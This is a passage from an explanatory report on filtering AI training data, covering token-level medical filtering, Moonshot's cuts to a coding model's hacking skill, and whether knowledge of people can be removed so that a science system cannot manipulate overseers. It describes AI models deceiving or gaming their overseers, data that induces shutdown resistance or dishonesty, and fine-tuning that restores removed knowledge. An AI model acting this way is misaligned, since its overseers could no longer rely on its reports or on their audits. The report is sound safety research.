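| Medical documents removed (of 100) | 72 | 98 |
| Biology documents removed (of 600) | 8 | 402 |
| Precision | 90% | about 20% |
| Recall | 72% | 98% |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The cautious filter has the better F1 score, but it leaves 28 medical documents in the training set, while the aggressive one leaves only two. If a model can learn the basics of medicine from 28 documents, the cautious filter has failed. The aggressive filter removes only about 4% of the non-medical documents, but those are two thirds of the biology documents. Filters tend to make mistakes on the subjects closest to the forget domain, which a scientific system may need.

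Rathi and Radford tested filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The aggressive filters made every model worse at the retain domain. But as the models grew, aggressive filtering came closer to the ideal of a model good at everything except medicine. Their explanation is that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the forget domain but only part of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the retain domain from what remains. In the example, that would mean learning biology from 198 documents instead of 600. A developer with a poor classifier can therefore compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, provided there is enough text to start with.

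### Filtering individual tokens

Much of the trade-off comes from having to keep or delete whole documents. One web page Rathi and Radford looked at is about growing vegetables in water and briefly mentions salmonella. Keeping the page leaves some medical text in the training set, but deleting it also removes the gardening text. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove only the medical words, which requires labeling every token.

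Labelling tokens by hand would take far too long, so they used a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It splits the activity inside a language model into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular theme, such as health information or drug research. The labelling then went as follows:

1. Claude wrote a short description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. This left 600 medical features.
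2. The researchers marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly.
3. They also marked any neighbouring token to which at least one medical feature responded, and repeated this until nothing changed. This is meant to catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", where "catheter" alone would be the obvious medical word.

Running this on an entire training set would take too much compute, so they used it to label a sample of about eight million tokens and trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier reads text in both directions because the word that shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program may come after it. On web pages, it reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large, the larger general model on which O'Brien and colleagues based their classifier.

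The researchers then compared two ways to use the labels. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it replaces them in the input with a blank marker. For example, in the sentence "The farmer caught leptospirosis, so the harvest was late," loss masking leaves the name of the disease in the input when the model predicts the late harvest, so the model might learn that leptospirosis keeps people from working. Under removal, it learns only that something happened to the farmer. Removal withholds more knowledge, but the sentences it leaves make less sense.

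### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They measured how well each model predicted medical papers and then asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. If C is the computing power spent on the filtered model and C₀ is what the unfiltered model needs, then

slowdown = C / C₀.

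Filtering whole documents slowed the largest model's training on medical text by a factor of about 30, and removing individual tokens slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000. After 7,000 hours of training with token removal, the model would predict medical text about as well as an ordinary model does after one hour. With document filtering, it would do as well as an ordinary model does after about 230 hours.

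The exact figure of 7,000 deserves some caution because it probably depends on extending the trend beyond the models that were trained. Computing power is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens, and the number of tokens was proportional to model size, so the largest model used about (1,800 / 61)² ≈ 870 times as much computing power as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less computing power than the largest would be smaller than any of them.

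The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that matter most are much larger. But the slowdown is relative to unfiltered models. Filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only much more slowly.

How well a model predicts medical text is only an indirect measure of its medical knowledge, so the researchers also gave their largest models exams and open questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the baseline, or less, while document filtering had a milder effect. Some wrong answers were obvious nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, but others were fluent, such as the claim that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. A filtered model may therefore mislead people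 about the removed subject unless developers train it to decline such questions.

Token filtering slightly lowered scores on the neighbouring subject of biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. When medical knowledge was reduced by the same amount, token-filtered models predicted biology papers better than document-filtered ones. Their medical knowledge was also harder to restore by fine-tuning. At the largest model size, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore it after token removal, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering, as after a leading unlearning method.

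Medicine and biology are about as closely related as two subjects can be, so separating them is a fairly demanding test of a filter's precision. However, medicine has an unusually distinctive vocabulary, including words like "catheter", which makes it easier to identify than most subjects.

### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

A model may need some knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. In research on toxic language, models that had read less of it were sometimes worse at recognising and declining toxic requests. Rathi and Radford tested whether the same happens with medicine. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer all others, then gave them new questions of both kinds.

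The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, but did not refuse other questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the baseline. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think token removal helps because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why toxic language is different, since insults mostly consist of words the model has seen in harmless contexts. If they are right, the advantage shouldn't extend to telling two removed subjects apart. The filtered models were good at separating medical from non-medical text but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed both subjects couldn't easily train the model to decline questions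 about one and discuss the other.

For a science-only system, this is encouraging for removing specialised subjects but less helpful for removing knowledge of people, which writers mostly express in everyday words. A filter that removed "want", "believe" and "afraid" wherever they occurred would damage most of the training set, and the model would still see these words in any passages the filter missed.

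### Where token filtering may fail

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. But a token classifier trained on less detailed labels, for whole documents or sentences, was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens.

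A more basic problem is that the classifier detects text about medicine, while a developer wants to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. The two usually overlap, but a passage on statistics might help a model judge a drug trial without mentioning illness. Rathi and Radford suggest choosing text by its measured influence on the unwanted ability, or arranging the training so that different abilities end up in separate parts of the network. They leave both for future work.

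Labelling also requires a model that already understands the subject. Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer building the most capable model yet has no stronger model to do the labelling, and nobody knows how good the labeller has to be. To remove knowledge of people, the developer would need a labeller that recognises social content at least as reliably as the new model could learn from it.

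Filtering may not keep getting more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford, whose largest model was tiny by current standards, warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages that slip through, or from a handful of examples in the prompt. They argue that filtering would still help because a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, giving monitoring systems more to detect, but this assumes that those systems can see the reasoning.

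They don't recommend filtering as the only safeguard. Filtering is especially awkward for knowledge with both good and bad uses, where a developer cares who receives the help. For such cases, they propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. The developer could make the full model by training the filtered one on the missing text, which would take much less compute than starting again.

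### Removing hacking skills from a coding model

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to limit a practical skill rather than knowledge of a fact-heavy subject like biology or medicine. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was about to make open-weight. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

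*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the effect. The model received the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, with a recently disclosed flaw, along with the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its own choosing. A version trained with the security material succeeded in 90.5% of tasks, and the released version in 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded in only 33.3%.

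| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material included | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The cuts prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Scores near 100% tend to understate differences in ability, and on the logistic curve used earlier to relate ability to success, the cuts prevented about a quarter of the improvement.

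Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot AI removed security material only from mid-training and reinforcement learning. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the new model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, not a model trained from scratch. Anything Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking during its original training would therefore have stayed in the weights, whereas the models in the biology and medicine experiments started with no knowledge at all. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, which makes it more like O'Brien and colleagues' questions with the abstract attached.

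But earlier knowledge can't explain the improvement by itself, because Kimi K3 had that knowledge too and solved only a third of the tasks. The score more than doubled during training that Moonshot had tried to clear of security material. Some of that material may have got past the filter, but the more likely reason is that exploiting a flaw mostly takes general skills. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does in unusual situations, and keep trying when something fails. Ordinary programming tasks teach all of this, and Moonshot kept them because they make the model useful. On a general test of coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

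Filtering should therefore work best when an ability depends on facts that appear almost nowhere outside the forget domain. A model can't use general reasoning to work out which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus, but if it understands programs, it can work out a good deal about how to break into one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related point that filtering seems to be more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

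A small model trained without medical text fails medical exams, but a larger, very capable one with a thorough knowledge of biology and chemistry might deduce how a drug acts on the body. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among the unsolved questions how much missing knowledge such a model could reconstruct, whether filtering can separate knowledge of how to attack computer systems from knowledge of how to defend them, and whether larger models need more thorough filtering.

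If persuasion resembles hacking, a model could learn much of it from explaining things clearly and arguing from evidence, which a scientific system has to do anyway. *Whether knowledge of people can be removed in the same way* discusses that comparison.

### What developers disclose about filtering

Most leading AI companies filter some training data for safety but publish little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, among others, had mentioned removing harmful text, but none had said precisely what or how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits, since describing a filter in detail means describing the training data.

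Some research from inside the companies is public. Rathi works at Anthropic, and he and Radford cite a 2025 experiment from the company's research blog in which Chen and colleagues filtered training documents to reduce knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that publishes such an experiment is interested in the method but may not use it in its products.

"Safety filtering" of training data does not always target specific dangerous subjects. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information from the data. It plans to add detection of individual harms, so the filtering it describes for Beam did not single out subjects such as biological weapons or hacking. For those subjects, the company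 relied on training the model to refuse.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Their task was easier in one respect, because databases already record which organism a sequence comes from, while sentences on the web have no label showing whether they contain knowledge of people.

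Moonshot's comparison is unusual because it gives the score with and without the removed material. Maier suggests that other companies could be asked for the same figures, though he notes that Moonshot released no information about the training data. The comparison was affordable because both versions started from the finished Kimi K3. To show the effect of filtering pre-training data, a company would have to pre-train two models, as O'Brien and colleagues did on a small scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results. A company could test its filter on smaller models instead, but it would have to assume that the effect carries over to the large one.

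## Whether knowledge of people can be removed in the same way

O'Brien and colleagues used an existing exam to define what their filter should remove. They admit that a developer releasing a real product has to define this more carefully, and that any definition usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. Nobody has written a comparable exam for knowledge of people. No published study appears to have set out to remove such knowledge from a training set and then measured what the model could still do. The evidence therefore comes from related experiments on foreign languages, images and toxic text.

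### Where the boundary would run

The definition of a human model suggests a simple rule, which is to remove any passage that would help a system predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. The table applies this rule to six kinds of text that a scientific system might learn from.

| Text | Keep | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Referee report | Errors found, restated as facts about the paper | The rest |
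| Clinical trial with a consent section | Methods, results, number of drop-outs | How staff explained the trial and won agreement |
| Game theory | The underlying mathematics | Reasoning about what another player expects |
| Epidemiology | How infections spread, with contact rates as numbers | Why people meet, or refuse a vaccine |
| Word problem about bargaining | The sum | The buyer and the seller |
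| Design of a transit system | Engineering, passenger counts | Surveys, forecasts of how travellers will react |

A referee report is another scientist's assessment of a paper submitted to a journal. Its subject is science, but thousands of these reports would also teach a model which claims experts doubt, which they accept without question and what wording satisfies them. That amounts to a model of an overseer, so the developer should remove the reports from the training data. Removing them would lose examples of how to find mistakes, but the developer could keep some of that information by rewriting "I am not convinced by equation 4" as "Equation 4 omits a factor of two."

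A system can judge whether a drug works without knowing how doctors talked patients into taking it. It does need to know how many patients dropped out of each group, because a drug looks better than it is if the sickest patients leave. So the system keeps those numbers, along with medical reasons for dropping out, such as a rash.

Game theory is the hardest case. Its theorems are mathematics, and biologists use them to explain animal behavior, but it is about how to choose when the outcome depends on what someone else expects, which a persuader also has to work out. Shah thought that anyone who keeps out models of people should probably keep out general reasoning about agents too. That would exclude game theory, including the parts that don't mention people. A very capable system might rebuild it from the remaining mathematics.

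In epidemiology, the simplest model of an outbreak needs only one number that depends on behaviour:

new infections per day = βSI / N.

Here N is the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease and I the number who have it. The rate β combines how often people meet with how easily the disease passes between them. A system can calculate with β without knowing why people meet. But in a real epidemic, frightened people stay at home and β falls. The system couldn't predict this, so somebody would have to give it the new value.

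Suppose a textbook problem asks for the price when a seller wants at least £60, a buyer will pay up to £100, and they split the difference. One such problem would teach a model very little about people, but a whole chapter of them would teach it that people haggle and hide their limits. The mathematics is just finding the midpoint of 60 and 100, so the developer can remove the people without losing any of it.

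Kumar and Garrabrant used designing a transit system as an example of a task for an AI without human models. Such an AI could learn about tunnels, signals and the number of passengers at each station. But a new line changes where people live and when they travel. The AI could produce a good design for a given demand without being able to predict the demand that design would create, so human planners would have to predict it.

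Most of these decisions keep one part of a document and remove another. A filter that works on whole documents would have to either discard a clinical trial report or keep its consent section, and one that works on single words would leave sentences incomplete. Rewriting the documents would preserve their meaning, but only a general language model could rewrite millions of papers, and the new wording would come from a model with extensive knowledge of people.

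### Traces of authors and readers

Even perfect sorting leaves text that people wrote for other people. A mathematician writes "clearly" where the reader ought to agree, and skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. To predict which step comes next, a model has to estimate what the author thought the reader would find obvious, which takes a little theory of mind. Programmers leave comments to warn the next programmer about likely mistakes. Even purely numerical data can reflect human behavior, since contact rates during an outbreak change at weekends and during school holidays.

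Proofs in a formal language carry fewer traces of people than scientific prose does, because they are written first for a computer to check. Measurements and protein sequences carry fewer still. But a system needs prose for the broad, loosely defined work that would make it most useful. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the traces, but mainly by building a narrower system.

### How little text may be enough

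Detailed facts about pathogens appear in a small share of documents, but almost all prose contains knowledge of people, so any filter will miss some of it. GPT-2 learned some French from the little that remained after non-English pages were filtered out of its training data, which gives a rough idea of what a model can learn from text that a filter misses.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web pages, after removing pages that weren't in English. A language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000, in phrases inside English pages. In one example, a man named Burr says he hates the word "perfume" and finds "parfum" somewhat better. Earlier research on learning to translate without paired texts had typically used about 500 times as much French.

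The researchers put a few sample translations in the prompt and had GPT-2 continue the text. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a human's from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, while the best system trained without paired texts scored 33.5.

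By that standard the filter mostly worked, since GPT-2 translated too poorly to be useful as a translator. But it translated much better from French into English than the other way, which Radford and colleagues attribute to its strong command of English. A model's existing skills help it learn from small amounts of text, so a science model that reasons well might learn more from stray remarks about people than their number suggests. The remaining French text was also unusually instructive because much of it came with a translation. Remarks about people often come with an explanation too, for instance when a forum post describes what someone did and then why.

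If a filter on a trillion tokens of scientific text let through one part in 4,000, the model would see 250 million tokens about people, or roughly 2,000 novels. That may exaggerate the danger, because dilution seems to weaken the effect. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on collections containing the same 96,000 unsafe images, such as scenes of violence. The share of generated pictures that were unsafe fell from 26.2% with a collection of one million images to 20.6% with eight million. If text works the same way, 2,000 novels scattered through a trillion tokens of science would teach a model less than they would in a small collection.

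Some social sense may also be inseparable from understanding language. Pragmatics is the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, such as recognizing that "Could you check the sensor?" is a request. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models use pragmatics and theory of mind together, as parts of one system. The experiments included disabling parts of models and then testing the models on irony, deceit and indirect speech, with grammar tests for comparison. If the two skills depend on each other, a model that understands requests will also have some theory of mind.

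### Working out what no document states

A filter can remove only information that is written down. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer information that their training data doesn't state. In one experiment, the training data gave only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model inferred that the city was Paris and used this to answer other questions. Models trained only on the results of coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and others trained on pairs of numbers could define the function that connected them. The models did this without examples in the prompt or written reasoning.

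Scientific papers contain clues of this kind about people. They report, for example, that neither patients nor doctors knew who had received the drug, that two people scored each scan separately, and that the researchers chose how to analyze the data before seeing it. A capable model could conclude that people tend to see what they hope to see, even if no document states this. It might then guess that a reader who hopes for a result will check it less carefully. That would be useful to a manipulator, though it doesn't reveal what any particular reader hopes for. The hidden facts in *Connecting the Dots* were also much simpler than a working knowledge of psychology.

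A model can also produce something new by combining harmless parts. Friedrich and colleagues tested their generators on 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 tried to elicit unsafe pictures. Removing every training image that a safety classifier flagged reduced the unsafe share from 20.6% to 16.6%, and removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged reduced it to 13.6%. The researchers suspect that much of the remainder comes from the generator's ability to combine what it has learned. A generator trained on pictures of knives and people can presumably draw a stabbing. A model might similarly persuade by choosing facts, ordering them and answering objections, all of which it can learn from science.

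Part of the remainder came from a ready-made component that the generator used to interpret prompts. The filter had no effect on that component, and replacing it with one trained for safety lowered the unsafe share to 9.6%. A science-only system would have the same weakness if its developer included a component that someone else had trained on general text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

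Training data can also change a model in ways that nobody would notice by reading the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on these numbers, sometimes developed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two small open-weight models. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect is little evidence about what happens in pre-training.

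But ordinary-looking data can have strange effects in other ways. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automatic searches to find 6,575 such datasets. A typical one has about 150 questions and answers that look like normal post-training data, but fine-tuning on it makes a model more likely to show one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. In one search method, a keyword filter and a language model deleted every answer that hinted at the behaviour, and some of the resulting datasets still made the behaviour more likely.

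The researchers asked machine learning experts to predict the effects of 64 sets. The experts were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, so a developer could screen data for such effects better with a model than by hand, though still far from perfectly.

Ye and colleagues were looking for these datasets, so the number they found doesn't show how common such data are. But the problem does occur by accident. They cite Anthropic's discovery, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

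These experiments are limited evidence about a science-only system, because the models already knew what cats are and what it means to resist a shutdown. The data changed which familiar behaviours they showed, but didn't teach them anything about cats. A model trained from scratch without text about people would have less for such data to bring out. The findings are therefore more worrying for a developer who tries to narrow a general model than for one who trains a model this way.

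### Two studies in which cleaner data backfired

Filtering worked well for biology and medicine, but two studies of toxic and otherwise harmful text had nearly the opposite result. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After pre-training, they taught each model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the refusals. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

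| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All of the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text, rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why things are harmful | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. They rewrote such material in a safer form and trained the model on that. For example, they turned the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

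In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which pushes a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

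| Treatment after pre-training | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic in every case after treatment. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but with weak steering it was less toxic and better at prediction than the strongly steered clean model. The benefit began to shrink once more than 10% of the training text was toxic.

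Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a network has more concepts than it has room for separate directions. They define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j other than i,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the two directions, each of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a tiny test network, entanglement was high for patterns that were rare in the training data and fell sharply as they became more common. A model that has seen little toxic text therefore probably stores toxicity mixed up with other things, and suppressing one disturbs the others.

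This could be a serious problem for a science-only system, because Garrabrant hoped that an overseer could treat any sign of thinking about people as a reason to stop. If a filter leaves only scraps of social knowledge, the model may store them in this tangled form, which could make them harder to detect than the fuller knowledge of people in a general system.

### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

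To explain why filtering worked so much better for them, O'Brien and colleagues first attacked some of the models that Maini and colleagues had released. The filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour made them behave badly.

As described earlier, they hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. On this view, training a model on bad material can help only when the aim is to control a propensity, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

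The hypothesis fits the results, including those of Rathi and Radford, whose model trained without medical text could be trained to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one. But O'Brien and colleagues call it speculation, and the studies differ in method as well as subject. The toxicity studies used smaller models and measured how well safety training worked afterwards, while the biology study mostly measured the model's knowledge. A fairer test, which nobody seems to have run, would filter a body of facts and a tendency out of the same training set and apply the same attacks to both.

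Manipulation involves both precise knowledge and propensities. The fact that people give more after first agreeing to a small request is precise knowledge, and a filter could remove the documents that describe it. A readiness to mislead people is a propensity. If the hypothesis is right, filtering won't reliably prevent it, and a model that has never seen manipulation may be harder to train not to mislead people. The developer might do better to keep some examples of manipulation and clearly label them as wrong, as Maini and colleagues did with harmful text.

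Judging what a listener knows and wants is a broad skill that a model can practise on almost any text. That makes it more like hacking than virology, and Moonshot found that removing security material from later training prevented only a small part of its model's progress at hacking. Judging listeners probably matters most for misleading an expert, and a filter is least likely to remove this skill.

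### What a filter could still take away

Specialised knowledge of how to influence people looks much easier to filter. Sales training, guides to interrogation, research on which campaign messages move which voters, and manuals for confidence tricks make up a small share of all text and have their own vocabulary, such as "foot in the door" and "loss aversion". A keyword list followed by a classifier, the design that worked for biology, should catch most of them. It should also catch most files on particular people and most descriptions of how developers test and monitor AI systems, which would be especially useful to a system trying to deceive its overseers.

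The size of the benefit is less certain. In the persuasion experiments, explicit psychological techniques added little to factual arguments when the aim was to change opinions, but helped more when the aim was to get people to act. Removing the handbooks might therefore do more to stop a system from getting someone to skip a safety check than to stop it from convincing them of a false result.

Some evidence also suggests that everyday social sense takes a lot of data to learn. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave two tests to GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. The first described everyday situations and asked questions such as how someone would feel afterwards, with three answers to choose from. GPT-3 got 55% right, more than 30 percentage points below people. The second used stories like the one about Sally's marble, with two possible answers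 to each question. GPT-3 correctly answered 90% to 100% of the questions about where the object was, but at most 60% of those about where someone thought it was. Sap and colleagues suspected that the kind of text in the training data partly explained the results.

Later models do much better, and one study put GPT-4 at the level of a six-year-old on such tasks. But in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) followed two families of models through training and found that the ability appears fairly late in pre-training, and only in models that are large enough and have seen enough text. A model of moderate size might therefore not learn it from the scraps that filtering leaves behind. They also found that post-training produced the biggest improvement on the stories that best test for theory of mind, so a developer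 who filters only the pre-training data misses an important stage.

Partial ignorance may still be useful, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee and relaxes other precautions. A system that understands people poorly will misjudge them more often, and it may have to ask questions that a better manipulator wouldn't need to ask. Each mistake or odd question gives an overseer a chance to notice the manipulation. In the image generators, even an incomplete filter cut unsafe pictures by about a fifth without measurably reducing quality.

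### An experiment that would decide the matter

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, propose training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", and then testing their theory of mind. They want to find out how the ability arises, partly because children's understanding of other minds develops along with their use of such words. A developer could extend the idea into a test of whether filtering makes a scientific system worse at manipulation. It would take four versions of a training set that is rich in science, each with the same number of tokens after filtering:

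| Version | What the developer removes |
|---|---|
| Control | Documents chosen at random |
| No handbooks | Specialised text on influencing people |
| No mental words | Sentences with "know", "believe", "want" and the like |
| No people | Everything that the boundary rule excludes |

The control matters because removing any large amount of text may make a model worse. The developer would train each version at several sizes and give all the models the same post-training, with rewards only for answers a computer can check, because human ratings or conversations written by a general model would put back some of what the filter took out. The developer would then compare models that do equally well at science.

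The first tests would measure social understanding, but their results can easily mislead. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may say that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to people. In one story, a woman finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a model that doesn't infer from "transparent" that she can see the popcorn will get her belief wrong. Humans also do worse on such versions. Single words can distort the results too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that, like people, they are more likely to assume a false belief when a story says that John "thinks" something than when it says where he looks.

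Each story should therefore come with a factual question of similar difficulty. If M is the share of correct answers about what people think, F the share of correct answers about facts, and the subscripts c and f stand for the control and the filtered model, the specifically social loss is

D = (M_c − M_f) − (F_c − F_f).

Suppose the control answers 85% of the questions about beliefs and 95% of the factual ones correctly, and the filtered model answers 60% and 90%. The filtered model scores 25 points lower on beliefs, but it also scores 5 points lower on facts, so 5 of the 25 probably reflect a general weakness, and D is 20 points.

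A low score on stories doesn't prove that a model can't manipulate anyone, so the main test would need people. Engineers who have agreed to take part would each discuss a choice between two alloys with one of the models, and would learn the full details afterwards. All the models would get the same measurements. The model would argue for the better alloy in half of the conversations and for the worse one in the rest. Without the honest half, the researchers couldn't tell whether a filtered model failed to mislead people only because it explains things badly. They would also test each model's propensity to mislead by recording how often it leaves out unfavourable measurements when nobody has told it to argue for either alloy.

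The models would have to be fairly large, because if the control model can't pass the tests that use stories about beliefs, there is no such ability for the filter to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, so an experiment of that size is possible outside the biggest companies, though models of that size might be too small.

The proposal would gain strong support if the model without people explained the better alloy as convincingly as the control did but was much worse at selling the worse alloy. If the model without handbooks was just as bad at selling the worse alloy, developers could get the same protection from a far cheaper filter. If all four models misled the engineers equally well, filtering out knowledge of people would have failed at its main purpose, whatever the story tests showed. If the filtered models fell behind at small sizes but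 caught up as they grew, the method would be least reliable for the systems its supporters worry about most.

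## How removed knowledge returns, and attempts to prevent it

Filtering determines only what a model knows when its training ends. People may then give the model documents, train it further or work with it for months, and any of these can restore some of the knowledge the developer left out. How much this matters depends largely on who holds the model's weights.

### Four routes back

The table compares a closed system, which a laboratory runs on its own computers, with an open-weight model.

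| Route | Closed laboratory system | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and search results | The laboratory can limit what the system reads | The user decides |
| Further training | Takes access to the weights, so the risks are theft and the laboratory's own updates | Anyone with suitable text and hardware can do it |
| Post-training on human ratings | A serious risk, because developers normally make assistants this way | The same risk before release; afterwards, users have easier routes |
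| Long contact with users | A serious risk if the system keeps notes or learns from its work | Depends on what the user connects it to |

Supplying documents restores removed knowledge quickly. In O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment, filtered models used facts in the prompt almost as well as an unfiltered model did. A laboratory could cut off its system's web access and give it only a library of papers and measurements. But the laboratory's own files also contain information about people. A project folder may well include the chief engineer's objections to the last three designs, so someone would have to screen these files as carefully as the training data for as long as the system is in use.

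In most published tests, the owner of an open-weight model trains it on the missing subject. Nobody seems to have measured how much a restricted model learns about people from ratings or long contact with them, although a closed laboratory would find these routes the hardest to block.

### Learning what raters approve of

A science assistant trained on people's ratings learns what people approve of. The ratings carry little information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so 100,000 choices carry at most 12.5 kilobytes, far less than the text of one novel. But all of it is about what the system's overseers approve of, and that knowledge makes their approval less reliable as an audit. A few simple rules, such as that raters seldom open the appendix, might be enough to do damage.

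Developers could reduce the problem by asking raters whether an answer is correct instead of whether they like it. Error-free verdicts would teach the model only about chemistry, but mistaken ones also reveal something about the raters. With an error rate of 5%, 100,000 verdicts would include 5,000 examples of false claims that people accept or true ones that they reject. Rewarding only what can be checked by computer or measurement would avoid raters altogether, but it gives no guidance on questions such as which of two explanations is clearer.

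In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built language models from which a developer can delete whole subjects. They don't know whether later training on instructions or human ratings would strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects. Their subjects included virology and nuclear physics, and ordinary ratings contain little information about either. Knowledge of people is harder to keep out because human ratings are information about people.

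### Working with the same people for months

An engineer who sends back a report with the comment "too long, just tell me the risk" has told the system something about how to get a report accepted. The comment disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system keeps notes between conversations or the developer trains the next version on old ones. After a year with the same 20 engineers, a system that retains these comments could have a detailed record of what each engineer checks and what each lets through.

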